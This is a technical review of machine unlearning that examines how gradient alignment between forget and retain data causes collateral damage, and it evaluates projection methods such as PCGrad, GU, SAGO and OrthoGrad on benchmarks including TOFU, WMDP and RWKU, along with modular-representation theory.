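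The losses are also very small. On 4,575 images, 0.31 points is about 14 images and 0.04 points is about two. The paper does not report how much results vary between runs. Six other versions weight the forget score three, five or seven times as heavily as the retain score, and four of them damaged close neighbours more than the baseline did.

Two differences from the couch experiment may explain the opposite result. The forget set there was half of one class, a compact group that most retained images lie far from. A random eighth of CIFAR-10 covers every class, so most retained images probably have a forgotten image nearby, and closeness does little to distinguish them. The baseline here also resets weights and trains on correct labels, so it never teaches the model a wrong answer for the forgotten images. The nearest retained images then help the model predict the forgotten ones correctly,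 as they do in retraining. If target mismatch causes localised damage, this kind of unlearning should produce little of it.

### What closeness implies about gradient alignment

Closeness in representation has predicted damage best when the forget set was a compact class or topic and the method pushed the model away from the correct answers. Most of these experiments did not measure gradients, and their results are only indirect evidence about gradient alignment because similar activations do not guarantee aligned gradients. The weight scores of Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues use gradients but discard the sign, so a weight can score highly on both sets even if the forget and retain gradients push it in opposite directions.

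Target mismatch also limits how well gradient alignment before unlearning can predict damage. In the two-parameter example, a target of 0 for the forgotten point leaves the unseen point's logit 4.27 away from its value after retraining, while a target of 3.2 leaves no error. Both cases have the same starting model, feature overlap and gradients of the ordinary training loss, and differ only in the target.

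## Removing the shared direction from the forgetting update

If the direction that the forget and retain gradients share causes collateral damage, deleting it from the forgetting update should reduce the damage without any change to the data or the starting model. *Gradient projection* subtracts from the forget gradient its component along the retain gradient:

$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2} \, g_r$$

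In the two-parameter example, with $g_f = (3, 4)$ and $g_r = (4, 3)$, the fraction is 24/25, or 0.96. Subtracting 0.96 × (4, 3) from $g_f$ leaves (−0.84, 1.12), whose dot product with $g_r$ is −3.36 + 3.36 = 0. A step along this vector does not change the retain loss to first order.

The projected step also forgets less. It raises the forget loss by

$$\eta \, (g_f \cdot g_f^{\perp}) = \eta \, \|g_f\|^2 \left(1 - \cos^2(g_f, g_r)\right)$$

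so the share of first-order forgetting that remains is $1 - \cos^2$. In the example, a step with $\eta = 0.01$ raises the forget loss by 0.02 instead of 0.25. A longer step can restore the lost forgetting, but damage from curvature grows with the square of the step length. The table assumes that the retain loss curves equally along the original and projected directions. The cosines of 0.426 and 0.999 come from Liang and Li's study of grokked models.

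| Cosine | First-order forgetting left | Step length for the original amount of forgetting | Curvature damage at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.426 | 82% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.96 | 8% | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 22 times | 500 times |

Projection depends on the direction of the retain gradient but not on its length. If $g_r$ shrinks to (0.04, 0.03), projection still removes 92 percent of the forgetting but prevents a rise of only 0.0024 in retain loss.

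Projection also doesn't stop ordinary training on retained data from reversing the forgetting. In the example, adding a descent step on the retain loss with weight $\alpha = 1$ lowers the retain loss by 0.25 but also lowers the forget loss by 0.22, so the model relearns the forget set. The combined step raises the forget loss only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.08.

### Choosing which gradients to protect

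Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, adapt PCGrad, a 2020 method for training one model on several tasks. PCGrad projects only when the two objectives' gradients conflict, which under gradient ascent means that $g_f \cdot g_r$ is positive. With $g_r = (-4, -3)$, ascent lowers the retain loss by 0.24, so PCGrad leaves the update unchanged. Unconditional projection would again reduce the update to (−0.84, 1.12), losing this improvement and most of the forgetting. GRU, an earlier unlearning method, applies the PCGrad rule once to all the parameters together.

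Projecting off the mean retain gradient protects only the average loss. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar et al., 2025) proposes OrthoGrad, which removes every component of the forget gradient that lies in the span of the individual gradients in a retain batch (the set of all their weighted sums). For example, if the retain gradients are (4, 3) and (−12, 3), the forget gradient (3, 4) is already orthogonal to their mean, so projecting off the mean changes nothing. But the two retain gradients span the whole plane, so OrthoGrad would remove the entire update. A real network has far more parameters than a batch has examples, so some of the update can remain.

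Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU), from Zhou and colleagues, keeps a small set of retain directions for each weight matrix whose update it projects, and refreshes the set periodically. Xiao and colleagues also treat parts of the network separately, but apply the PCGrad rule to the mean retain gradient in each module. Suppose two modules have one parameter each, with forget gradient (1, 1) and retain gradient (2, −1). Ascent along the forget gradient raises the retain loss through the first module and lowers it through the second. A single PCGrad projection across both modules leaves (0.6, 1.2), which preserves 90 percent of the first-order forgetting, and the two effects on the retain loss cancel. Module-wise projection leaves (0, 1), which preserves 50 percent of the forgetting and lowers the retain loss. In general, module-wise PCGrad never preserves more first-order forgetting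 than a single projection.

SAGO, also from Xiao and colleagues, chooses a gradient separately for each parameter. It uses the forgetting gradient where the two objectives' gradients have the same sign, and the retain gradient where they have opposite signs. In the example with (3, 4) and (4, 3), ascent conflicts with retention on both parameters, so SAGO uses only the retain gradient.

When both objectives have equal weight, SAGO's update is not always closer in direction to the retain gradient than PCGrad's, although Xiao and colleagues claim it is. For example, if the retain gradient is (1, 1) and the gradient of the forgetting objective is (10, 0.1), the update's cosine with the retain gradient is 0.71 for SAGO and 0.77 for PCGrad.

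When deletion requests arrive one after another, a later update can restore what an earlier one removed. A developer can prevent this by also projecting gradients saved from earlier requests out of each new update. However, each request adds protected directions, which leaves fewer directions available for the next update, and the saved gradients become outdated as the parameters change.

### The step the optimiser takes

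Zhou and colleagues prove that an update leaves the loss on each retained example unchanged to first order if and only if it is orthogonal to every retained example's gradient. Such an update also leaves the loss on any group of retained examples unchanged to first order, because the gradient of the group's loss is a sum of individual gradients. Among orthogonal updates up to a given length, the projected forget gradient produces the most first-order forgetting.

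The parameters' movement must be orthogonal to the retain gradient, but that movement is not always proportional to the gradient given to the optimiser. Adam, for example, divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size, $\sqrt{v}$. Suppose this estimate is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. An ordinary projection still gives Adam the vector (−0.84, 1.12), but Adam moves the parameters along (−0.21, 1.12), which is no longer orthogonal to the retain gradient.

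To correct this, the projection must use a dot product that weights each parameter by $1/\sqrt{v}$. The table shows the loss changes per unit of learning rate under each choice, calculated for the same two gradients without momentum.

| Projection | Direction of Adam's step | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.75, 4) | +18.25 | +15 |
| Ordinary dot product | (−0.21, 1.12) | +3.85 | +2.52 |
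| Weighted by $1/\sqrt{v}$ | (−0.40, 0.54) | +0.94 | 0 |
| Weighted by $1/v$ | (−0.53, 0.18) | −0.88 | −1.58 |

The $1/v$ weighting corrects for Adam's scaling twice, which in this example makes the model relearn the forget set. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm implies a weighting of $1/v$, but their later ablation, a test that changes one component, gives $1/\sqrt{v}$. Even the correct weighting does not guarantee orthogonality, because Adam's momentum adds earlier gradients to the current step.

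In the ablation, Adam's scaling gave only a modest benefit. On Llama-3.2-3B, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.17 with Adam's scaling and 0.21 with the ordinary dot product. On the retain set, it was 0.78 with Adam's scaling and 0.76 with the ordinary dot product.

### How GU differs from its theory

In practice, GU protects much less than the whole retain-gradient span. It projects updates only in the last few transformer blocks, the final normalisation and the output layer. Other layers, if trainable, can still receive the harmful component. GU computes its protected directions from the gradient of the KL divergence between the current and original models' predictions on retained text. This gradient is zero at the start of unlearning, so it gives no useful direction until the model has begun to drift.

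GU's published algorithm also restores some of the component it projects away. In each protected direction, it keeps the forgetting component if the two objectives' gradients have opposite signs, up to half the length of the orthogonal part. Because the algorithm descends on both objectives, these components raise the retain loss, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as lowering it. Unless the code reverses the sign, GU restores harmful components and discards helpful ones. Its results therefore don't isolate the effect of projection.

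### GU's results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning methods, using three Llama models and TOFU forget sets of three sizes. The table shows extraction strength for Llama-3.2-3B after it unlearned 10 percent of the TOFU authors. UNDIAL trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions.

| Base method | Forget set, without GU | Forget set, with GU | Retain set, without GU | Retain set, with GU |
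|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent with retain training | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| SimNPO | 0.203 | 0.121 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| UNDIAL | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| WGA | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Before unlearning, extraction strength was 0.89 on the forget set and 0.87 on the retain set. GU hardly helped gradient ascent with retain training, the base method the theory describes most directly. Most of the retained text remained hard to extract. GU helped UNDIAL far more.

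GU improved extraction strength on the retain set in 66 of the 72 comparisons. Forgetting improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and worsened in 21. In 29 comparisons, none of the four reported scores worsened. GU therefore usually improved retention, but it often worsened forgetting, privacy or general usefulness.

Removing part of a forgetting gradient reduces first-order forgetting, so projection alone does not explain why SimNPO forgot more with GU. One possible reason is that GU also restricts the retain gradient to the same small set of protected directions, which may weaken the retain training that would otherwise reverse the forgetting. Adam's rescaling cannot be the whole explanation, because GU also lowered SimNPO's extraction strength on the forget set from 0.42 to 0.20 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

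The results on MUSE and WMDP were mixed. For MUSE, the table gives extraction strength on the forget set and overlap with the correct answers to retained questions. For WMDP, it gives accuracy on the cybersecurity questions and on MMLU. Arrows show the change when Zhou and colleagues added GU.

| Benchmark | Base method | Forget score | Retain score | Forget and retain scores before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
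| MUSE Books | Ascent with retain training | 0.008 → 0.008 | 0 → 0 | 0.92, 0.69 |
| MUSE Books | SimNPO | 0.141 → 0.081 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.92, 0.69 |
| MUSE News | SimNPO | 0.178 → 0.096 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.29, 0.55 |
| WMDP | Ascent with retain training | 24.2% → 23.8% | 47.7% → 49.4% | 44.5%, 58.5% |
| WMDP | SimNPO | 41.9% → 41.8% | 56.6% → 56.6% | 44.5%, 58.5% |
| WMDP | WGA | 24.6% → 38.2% | 25.5% → 55.0% | 44.5%, 58.5% |

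On MUSE Books, gradient ascent with retain training destroyed the model's answers on the retain data, with or without GU. On WMDP, GU restored the general knowledge that the model had lost under WGA, but it also restored much of the model's accuracy on cybersecurity, which it was meant to forget. Gradient ascent with retain training gives the fairest comparison on WMDP because the runs with and without GU forgot nearly the same amount. There, GU recovered fewer than two of the roughly 11 points of MMLU accuracy lost to unlearning.

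### Module-wise projection and SAGO

Xiao and colleagues report a larger benefit from projection, which they applied to Zephyr-7B on WMDP and to Llama-3-8B on RWKU, the benchmark of knowledge about real people. The table gives percentage accuracy for WMDP biology and MMLU. For RWKU, it gives a score for how much of the correct answer the model reproduces, for forgotten people and for neighbouring facts.

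| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Forgotten people | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Ascent with retain training | 24.7 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| The same, with module-wise PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| The same, with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| SimNPO with retain training | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| The same, with module-wise PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
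| The same, with SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

For ascent with retain training, module-wise PCGrad raised MMLU accuracy by 28 points at almost the same biology accuracy. Both biology scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they cannot be used to tell whether unlearning had gone further in one run than in the other. The very low MMLU score without projection suggests that the model in that run had collapsed.

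Module-wise projection did slightly better than a single projection over all parameters. On WMDP biology, with forgetting nearly equal, MMLU accuracy was 53.0 percent with module-wise projection and 51.0 percent with a single projection. On cybersecurity, the figures were 58.5 and 58.1 percent.

Knowledge of neighbouring facts on RWKU remained badly damaged. The retained training text was Wikipedia passages about 50 other people, and protecting the gradients from those passages evidently did not protect all the facts close to the forgotten people. SAGO with SimNPO preserved more of the neighbouring facts than SimNPO alone, but it also forgot less.

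Differences between baselines can affect MMLU accuracy more than projection does. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment on WMDP cybersecurity, gradient ascent with retain training and no projection scored 55.6 percent on MMLU. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the same model trained with the same losses scored only 49.4 percent with GU. Forget accuracy was about 24 to 25 percent in both.

### Projecting off individual examples

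Shamsian and colleagues tested OrthoGrad's use of individual gradients on Whisper-Tiny, a speech-recognition model that had to stop transcribing one speaker. The table gives the share of words transcribed incorrectly, averaged over five speakers, with standard deviations. A good method produces high error on unseen recordings of the forgotten speaker and low error on the test set. Some versions train only low-rank adapters instead of all the weights.

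| Method | Forgotten speaker, unseen recordings | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 ± 6.4 | 11.1 |
| Project off the mean | 64.3 ± 35.5 | 29.4 ± 14.1 |
| Project off individual gradients | 96.4 ± 7.0 | 26.9 ± 0.6 |
| Project off the mean, with adapters | 63.3 ± 35.4 | 41.2 ± 25.7 |
| Project off individual gradients, with adapters | 81.2 ± 24.0 | 16.4 ± 0.3 |
| Full OrthoGrad, with adapters and retain training | 98.5 ± 3.3 | 14.0 ± 0.6 |

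Projecting off individual gradients made the results much more consistent and produced stronger forgetting. But without adapters, it lowered average test error by only 2.5 points. Adding adapters lowered the error by another 10.5 points, so projection alone does not account for the final result.

The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where an image classifier had to unlearn 5,000 randomly chosen training images. Test accuracy was 70.1 percent with the mean gradient and 71.8 percent with individual gradients, at almost the same forget accuracy. Adapters reduced the difference to 0.6 percentage points. The full method reached only 73.3 percent, compared with 82.0 percent before unlearning.

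OrthoGrad did better on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. When a vision transformer had to forget randomly chosen images, OrthoGrad reduced test accuracy from 81.1 to 78.2 percent, while GDR-GMA, a projection method that uses mean gradients, reduced it to 75.5 percent. Accuracy on the forget set was 81.0 percent for OrthoGrad and 80.4 percent for GDR-GMA. When the forget set was a whole class, OrthoGrad left test accuracy at 80.7 percent, but SSD, which weakens parameters tied to the forget set, left it at 80.9 percent without any projection. The gradients for a whole class tend to have low alignment with those for the retain data, so projection has less harm to prevent.

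### What the ImageNet cosines show

Shamsian and colleagues tracked the cosine between forget and retain gradients while a ResNet-18 classifier unlearned ImageNet images. They report that it was consistently non-zero and infer that the gradients were not highly aligned. This does not follow, because a cosine of 0.999 is also non-zero and leaves only 0.2 percent of first-order forgetting after projection. To show that enough forgetting remained, they would need to show that the cosine was well below 1 in absolute value.

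Even a low cosine between the forget gradient and the mean retain gradient would not show how much of the forget gradient OrthoGrad removes, because OrthoGrad projects out the span of the individual retain gradients in a batch. The forget gradient can be orthogonal to their mean and still lie entirely in their span, as in the example with retain gradients (4, 3) and (−12, 3).

On CIFAR-10, projection left the forget gradient with on average 24.1 percent of its original length for whole-class forgetting and 22.9 percent for random forgetting. Shamsian and colleagues take these non-zero lengths as evidence that enough of the update remains. The method could reach its target forget accuracy, but the share of first-order forgetting left in each projected gradient is the square of the remaining length, only about 6 percent for whole-class forgetting and 5 percent for random forgetting.

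### Encouraging agreement or selecting parts of the network

Learning to Unlearn while Retaining (LUR), from Patel and Qiu, tries to move the model to a point where the two objectives agree, instead of cutting away their disagreement. It takes a trial descent step on the retain loss, evaluates the forgetting loss there, and then updates the original parameters. If $L_u$ is the forgetting loss that the algorithm minimises and $a$ is the length of the trial step relative to the retain gradient, then

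$$L_u(\theta - a \nabla L_r) \approx L_u(\theta) - a \, (\nabla L_u \cdot \nabla L_r)$$

Minimising this expression favours a larger dot product between the objectives' gradients. Under gradient ascent, this means a smaller dot product between the ordinary training gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$. The method can also increase the dot product by making the gradients longer, so their cosine may not improve. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, Patel and Qiu found higher cosines between the objectives' gradients during LUR than during the usual combined training.

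When LUR removed a random 10 percent of CIFAR-10, its scores differed from the retrained model's by an average of 0.89 points across forget accuracy, test accuracy, retain accuracy and a membership inference score. The next best method differed by 1.62 points. When half the data was removed, LUR differed by 2.62 points and SalUn by 2.18. Better gradient agreement therefore did not always give the closest match to retraining. The comparison also includes methods with different forgetting losses, so it does not isolate the effect of gradient agreement.

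Another approach, from Sondej and Yang's *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (2025), is to find common directions in the activations and in the gradients at each module's output, and remove them before computing the update. Because the overlap between a layer's weight gradients is the product of the overlaps in its activations and output gradients, removing either of those overlaps is enough to remove the overlap between the weight gradients. For example, if a forgotten activation is (10, −1) and a retained one is (10, 1), removing the first component from the forgotten activation lowers their cosine similarity from 0.98 to −0.10.

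CURE divides parameters by *circuit*, a group of components that together carry out a computation. It can then treat circuits used mainly for the forget data or mainly for the retain data differently from circuits used for both. Its effectiveness depends on how well this division separates the two kinds of data, because updates to a shared circuit still have to meet both objectives.

### How far the protection extends

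Removing the shared direction protects the retain loss only to first order, so curvature can still raise it. The gradients also change after every step, so a method must keep recomputing the protected directions.

A small batch gives an incomplete picture of these directions. Suppose all gradients have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.05. If OrthoGrad projects off $k$ retained gradients, the fraction of first-order damage left on a new retained example is

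$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05k}$$

This calculation gives 54 percent for 16 retained examples and 7 percent for 256, but neither figure was measured. Projecting out the mean gradient of the same batch works equally well in this symmetric case. Using individual gradients is better than using the mean only when the retained examples differ in how they overlap with the forget set.

The choice of retained data matters too. Shamsian and colleagues repeated random forgetting on CIFAR-10, using ImageNet images of the same classes as the retained data. Test accuracy fell to 68.4 percent, from 73.4 percent with retained CIFAR-10 images, while forget accuracy was almost the same. Using all the remaining CIFAR-10 training images instead of 5,000 did not help, leaving test accuracy at 73.3 percent.

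GU's results do not show a clear benefit from protecting more directions either. On Llama-3.2-1B, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.12 whether GU protected up to one, eight or 32 directions per weight matrix, and general usefulness hardly changed. If protecting the whole span of retain gradients were essential, adding directions should have changed usefulness more.

### What projection reveals about the cause of damage

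Projection gives stronger causal evidence than comparing different forget sets, because the experimenter can remove only the shared component while keeping the model, data and base method the same. The large improvement in MMLU accuracy with PCGrad on WMDP supports the claim that this component causes much of the damage from gradient ascent.

A smaller forgetting update could also explain some of the benefit. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the weights of the two losses to match forgetting as closely as possible, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it when forget accuracy is at chance level. A better control would remove an equally long component that the forget and retain gradients do not share. If that protected the model just as well, the shared direction would not be the reason for the benefit.

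The forget and retain gradients were more aligned under PCGrad than under the ordinary sum. During unlearning on WMDP cybersecurity, the average cosine between the forgetting and retaining objectives was −0.52 with PCGrad and −0.40 with the ordinary sum. Under gradient ascent, these correspond to gradient alignments of 0.52 and 0.40. PCGrad still gave higher MMLU accuracy, 58.5 percent compared with 55.6 percent, because it removed the shared component from the update, although it also forgot slightly less.

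Other methods can avoid damage without projection. DUCK moves the features of forgotten images towards the centre of another class. With all the remaining CIFAR-10 training data available, it left test accuracy at 82.0 percent after random forgetting, the same as before unlearning, while OrthoGrad left it at 73.3 percent. Both had a forget accuracy of about 81 to 82 percent. The forgetting objective and the rest of the training procedure therefore also affect how much damage occurs. Projection experiments show that removing a shared component can help a given model, but they do not test whether training a model to have lower gradient alignment would make unlearning easier.

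## Why modular representations should lower gradient alignment, and when they would not

If a model used entirely different parameters for forget data and retained data, a forgetting step could not damage the retained data. Suppose that a model has two parameters, and that only the first affects its predictions on forget data and only the second affects its predictions on retained data. The gradients are then

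$$g_f = (a, 0), \qquad g_r = (0, b)$$

and their dot product is zero whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. This is the extreme case of a *modular representation*, an internal organisation in which different kinds of data rely on largely different parts of the network.

Disjoint parameters give more protection than orthogonal gradients. The gradients (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are orthogonal, but both parameters affect the retained data, so a forgetting update can still raise the retain loss through curvature. If the retained predictions do not depend on the first parameter, no change to it, however large, can raise the retain loss. A zero retain gradient does not guarantee this independence. For example, if a unit's current weights make it output zero on every retained input, its incoming weights have a zero retain gradient, but a large forgetting update can make the unit active on retained data. A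 fixed gate prevents this by keeping the unit off for retained data, whatever its weights.

### Adding shared parts

Real networks share some of their parameters. A language model uses the same embeddings (the vectors that represent its input tokens) and the same early layers for text on every subject. With a shared block, the gradients become

$$g_f = (a, 0, s_f), \qquad g_r = (0, b, s_r)$$

and the dot product is $s_f \cdot s_r$. Only the shared block contributes to the weighted sum that gives the whole-model cosine. If it holds 20 percent of each squared gradient length and has a cosine of 0.9, the whole-model cosine is 0.18. Freezing the shared block during unlearning would remove the first-order damage and keep 80 percent of the first-order forgetting. However, the block would also keep anything it had learned from the forget data.

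### Evidence from continual learning

In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, researchers have long used separate parts of the network to stop new tasks from overwriting old ones. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* tests nearly disjoint parameters directly. The paper set the weights from the task signal by hand, so that each hidden unit received a positive bias in one task and a negative bias in the other. When the network then learned the two tasks in turn, it no longer forgot the first.

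Such results carry over to unlearning only in part, because a positive dot product between the gradients is harmful in unlearning but helpful in continual learning. In continual learning, a descent step on a new task changes the loss on an old one by about $-\eta \, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$, so a positive dot product lowers the old task's loss. Separate parameters prevent damage in both settings, but similar tasks can help each other in continual learning and are especially hard to separate in unlearning.

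Under Dale's principle, each unit in a network either excites or inhibits all the units it feeds. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in a network built this way, gradients were more aligned for tasks that shared a mapping from stimulus to response, and roughly orthogonal for tasks with opposing mappings. This pattern would be useful only in continual learning, because unlearning one of the aligned tasks by gradient ascent would tend to damage the other.

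*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compared one recurrent network of 50 units with two separate modules of 25 units each. The networks learned where plants belong on a dial in summer and winter, with a fixed angle between the two positions. They then learned new plants with the same angle, a slightly different angle or a very different one, and returned to the first task. The modular network showed little interference in any condition. The single network had the most interference when the angles were very different and the initial weights were small. With the same angle, or with larger initial weights, it did about as well as the modular one.

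Korte and colleagues describe the modules as coupled through a shared output layer, but in their equations, an input from the first task leaves the second module's output at zero. That input therefore produces no gradient for the output weights connected to the second module. The two tasks share no parameters, so the low interference follows from the design. Bias terms, which the equations omit, could add some overlap.

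Partial separation is less reliable. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) reviews context-dependent gating, which turns on a different subset of units for each task. On a sequence of tasks made by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits, gating did poorly alone and best when combined with a method that protects weights important for earlier tasks. Gating may have done poorly alone because the subsets overlap. If each task uses a random fifth of the units, ten later tasks will together reuse about 89 percent of the first task's units.

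### The model in Liang and Li

Liang and Li use a similar picture of partly overlapping modules to explain why grokked models had lower gradient cosines in their experiments. They divide the parameters into $m$ modules of equal size and make four assumptions:

- Each example activates each module independently with probability $p$.
- A module's gradient is zero when the module is inactive and has a fixed length $\ell$ when it is active.
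- Gradients from different modules are orthogonal.
- If two examples activate the same module, their gradients there have cosine $\rho$.

The requirement that inactive modules have zero gradient makes the model modular. Different modules contain different parameters, so the orthogonality assumption would hold for any division of any network and adds nothing.

The theorem states that the expected cosine between the gradients of two examples is $p\rho$. To prove it, Liang and Li first calculate the expected dot product. Both examples activate a given module with probability $p^2$, and such a module contributes $\rho\ell^2$. Each example activates $pm$ modules on average, which gives its expected squared length. For two examples with gradients $g$ and $g'$,

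$$\mathbb{E}[g \cdot g'] = m p^2 \rho \, \ell^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\|g\|^2\right] = m p \, \ell^2$$

Dividing the expected dot product by the expected squared length leaves $p\rho$. With $p = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the result is 0.45.

This last step replaces the expectation of a ratio with a ratio of expectations, which are not generally equal. With two modules and $p = 0.5$, averaging the cosine over all pairs for which it is defined gives about $0.65\rho$ instead of $0.5\rho$. The difference shrinks with more modules, and with 100 the average is within 1 percent of $0.5\rho$. The theorem is therefore a good approximation for pairs of examples in a network with many modules.

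### Why the result does not extend to whole sets

Unlearning usually applies the mean gradient of many examples. Liang and Li add a corollary stating that the mean gradients of large forget and retain sets also have a cosine of about $p\rho$. The corollary does not follow from their assumptions, as the following calculation (not in their paper) shows.

Every pair of different examples has the same expected dot product, whether the two come from the same set or from different sets. The averaging formula for equal pairwise cosines therefore applies with $c = p\rho$, if one divides expectations as in the theorem. For two sets of $n$ examples with mean gradients $\bar g_f$ and $\bar g_r$, it gives

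$$\cos(\bar g_f, \bar g_r) \approx \frac{n \, p\rho}{1 + (n-1) \, p\rho}$$

For $p\rho = 0.45$, the values are:

| Examples in each set | Cosine according to the corollary | Cosine implied by the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.999 |

The cosine approaches 1 as the sets grow, for any positive $p\rho$. Two individual examples may activate different modules, but each large set activates every module at the same rate $p$. A smaller $p$ only increases the number of examples needed to reach a given cosine.

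The same error affects the estimate of how modular the grokked networks are. Liang and Li take a measured cosine of about 0.45, assume $\rho$ is about 0.9, and conclude that each example activates roughly half the modules. If the measurement compared mean gradients over 1,000 examples in each set, $p\rho$ would have to be about 0.0008 under the model, so each example would activate fewer than one module in a thousand.

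Even for single pairs, the estimate depends on the assumed value of $\rho$. A cosine of 0.45 fits equally well with a network that always uses every module and has a within-module cosine of 0.45. The drop in gradient cosine after grokking is therefore not enough on its own to show that the network became more modular.

A positive $\rho$ also cannot hold at an exact minimum of the training loss, because gradients that share a direction in every module cannot cancel. The model can therefore apply only if training is incomplete or something else, such as weight decay, balances the remaining gradient.

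### Comparing activity profiles

Letting the two kinds of data activate the modules at different rates repairs the argument. Let $f_i$ be the share of forget examples that activate module $i$, and $r_i$ the share of retained examples. The lists of these rates are the two sets' *activity profiles*. If the other assumptions stay the same, the mean forget gradient in module $i$ tends towards $f_i$ times a vector common to both sets, and the mean retain gradient towards $r_i$ times the same vector. For large sets, the cosine is therefore

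$$\cos(\bar g_f, \bar g_r) \approx \frac{\sum_i f_i \, r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_i^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

This is simply the cosine of the two activity profiles, since $\rho$ cancels. The table gives calculated values for networks with four modules.

| Forget profile | Retain profile | Cosine for large sets |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 1 |
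| (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.54 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.25 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |

In this model, modularity lowers gradient alignment between large sets only if the boundaries between modules match the boundary between forget and retain data. Sparse activation alone is not enough, because sets with identical module profiles have a cosine of 1 even when each example uses only 1 percent of the modules. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) cites earlier evidence that sparse representations can reduce interference but impair generalisation and the learning of new tasks.

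Forget and retain gradients can also differ within a module that both sets use. If, in each module, two gradients have a cosine of 0.9 when they come from the same set but only 0.3 when they come from different sets, the large-set cosine is a third of the value in the table. Low alignment therefore doesn't prove that the two sets use different modules.

Matching boundaries also make it easier to choose which parameters to update. With the profiles that give a cosine of 0.25, updating only the first module keeps 96 percent of the first-order forgetting but only 25 percent of the first-order damage. If every module has the same rate for both sets, updating one of the four modules keeps a quarter of each, so the damage per unit of forgetting stays the same.

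The remaining damage is uneven. In the same example, a tenth of the retained data points activate the first module. If the forgetting step updates the whole network, the first-order damage is four times as large for a retained data point that activates all four modules as for one that activates only the last three.

### Removing a topic and removing random examples

A network that handled biology in one module and history in others would be well suited to forgetting biology. But if it had to forget a random tenth of the articles in every subject, the forget and retain profiles would be nearly identical, however specialised the modules were. This agrees with the earlier finding that gradient cosines are low for whole-class forget sets and high for random ones, although those experiments did not measure modules.

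Small random requests are an exception. When one example is removed from a very large dataset, the model in Liang and Li implies a cosine of $\sqrt{p\rho}$ between its gradient and the mean retain gradient. This is 0.67 for $p\rho = 0.45$ and 0.22 for $p\rho = 0.05$, so sparser activation does lower the alignment. For $p\rho = 0.45$, the cosine reaches 0.94 when the request covers ten random examples, which removes most of the advantage. A network might also store memorised details separately from general knowledge. That separation would be useful for a random forget set, even though it is not based on subject.

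Liang and Li tried gradient ascent on random images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a forget rate of 15 percent. Forget accuracy fell to 61.4 percent for the grokked model and 63.0 percent for the early-stopped one, a much smaller difference than their description of precise, "surgical" unlearning suggests. The grokked model's retain accuracy fell to 67.4 percent. Their grokked CIFAR-10 models classified every training image correctly before unlearning, so this one lost about 39 points on the forget set and 33 on the retain set.

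### Whether learned modules have the right boundaries

Building a network from modules does not ensure that each module learns a separate subject. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this with artificial tasks in which each example follows one of several known rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers. They gave each network as many modules as there were rules, then recorded how strongly each rule activated each module, which produced an activity profile for every rule.

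In one example of a failure Mittal and colleagues call *collapse*, one module never activated and another handled two rules. If a developer wanted the network to forget one of those two rules and keep the other, both rules would have the same profile, so the separate modules would not help. Mittal and colleagues also built networks that assigned each rule to its own module from the start. These did better than networks that had to learn the assignment, which only slightly outperformed ordinary networks. Correct specialisation helped most when there were many rules.

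Many large language models offer a natural test because they use *mixture-of-experts* layers, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, the experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis of Mixtral, an open model of this kind, in which each expert's share of the text varied little between sources. The researchers concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. If so, text on two topics would have similar activity profiles across experts, and the boundaries between experts would be little use for removing one topic.

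*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) proposes a specialisation score that can help test this for other models. An expert scores 0 if it processes groups of tokens in the same proportions as its whole layer does, and close to 1 if it concentrates on a narrow group. If the groups were forget and retain tokens and every expert scored 0, the two profiles would be proportional and their cosine would be 1. Another version of the score uses the words that an expert's output promotes, because an expert may receive varied text but have a specialised effect.

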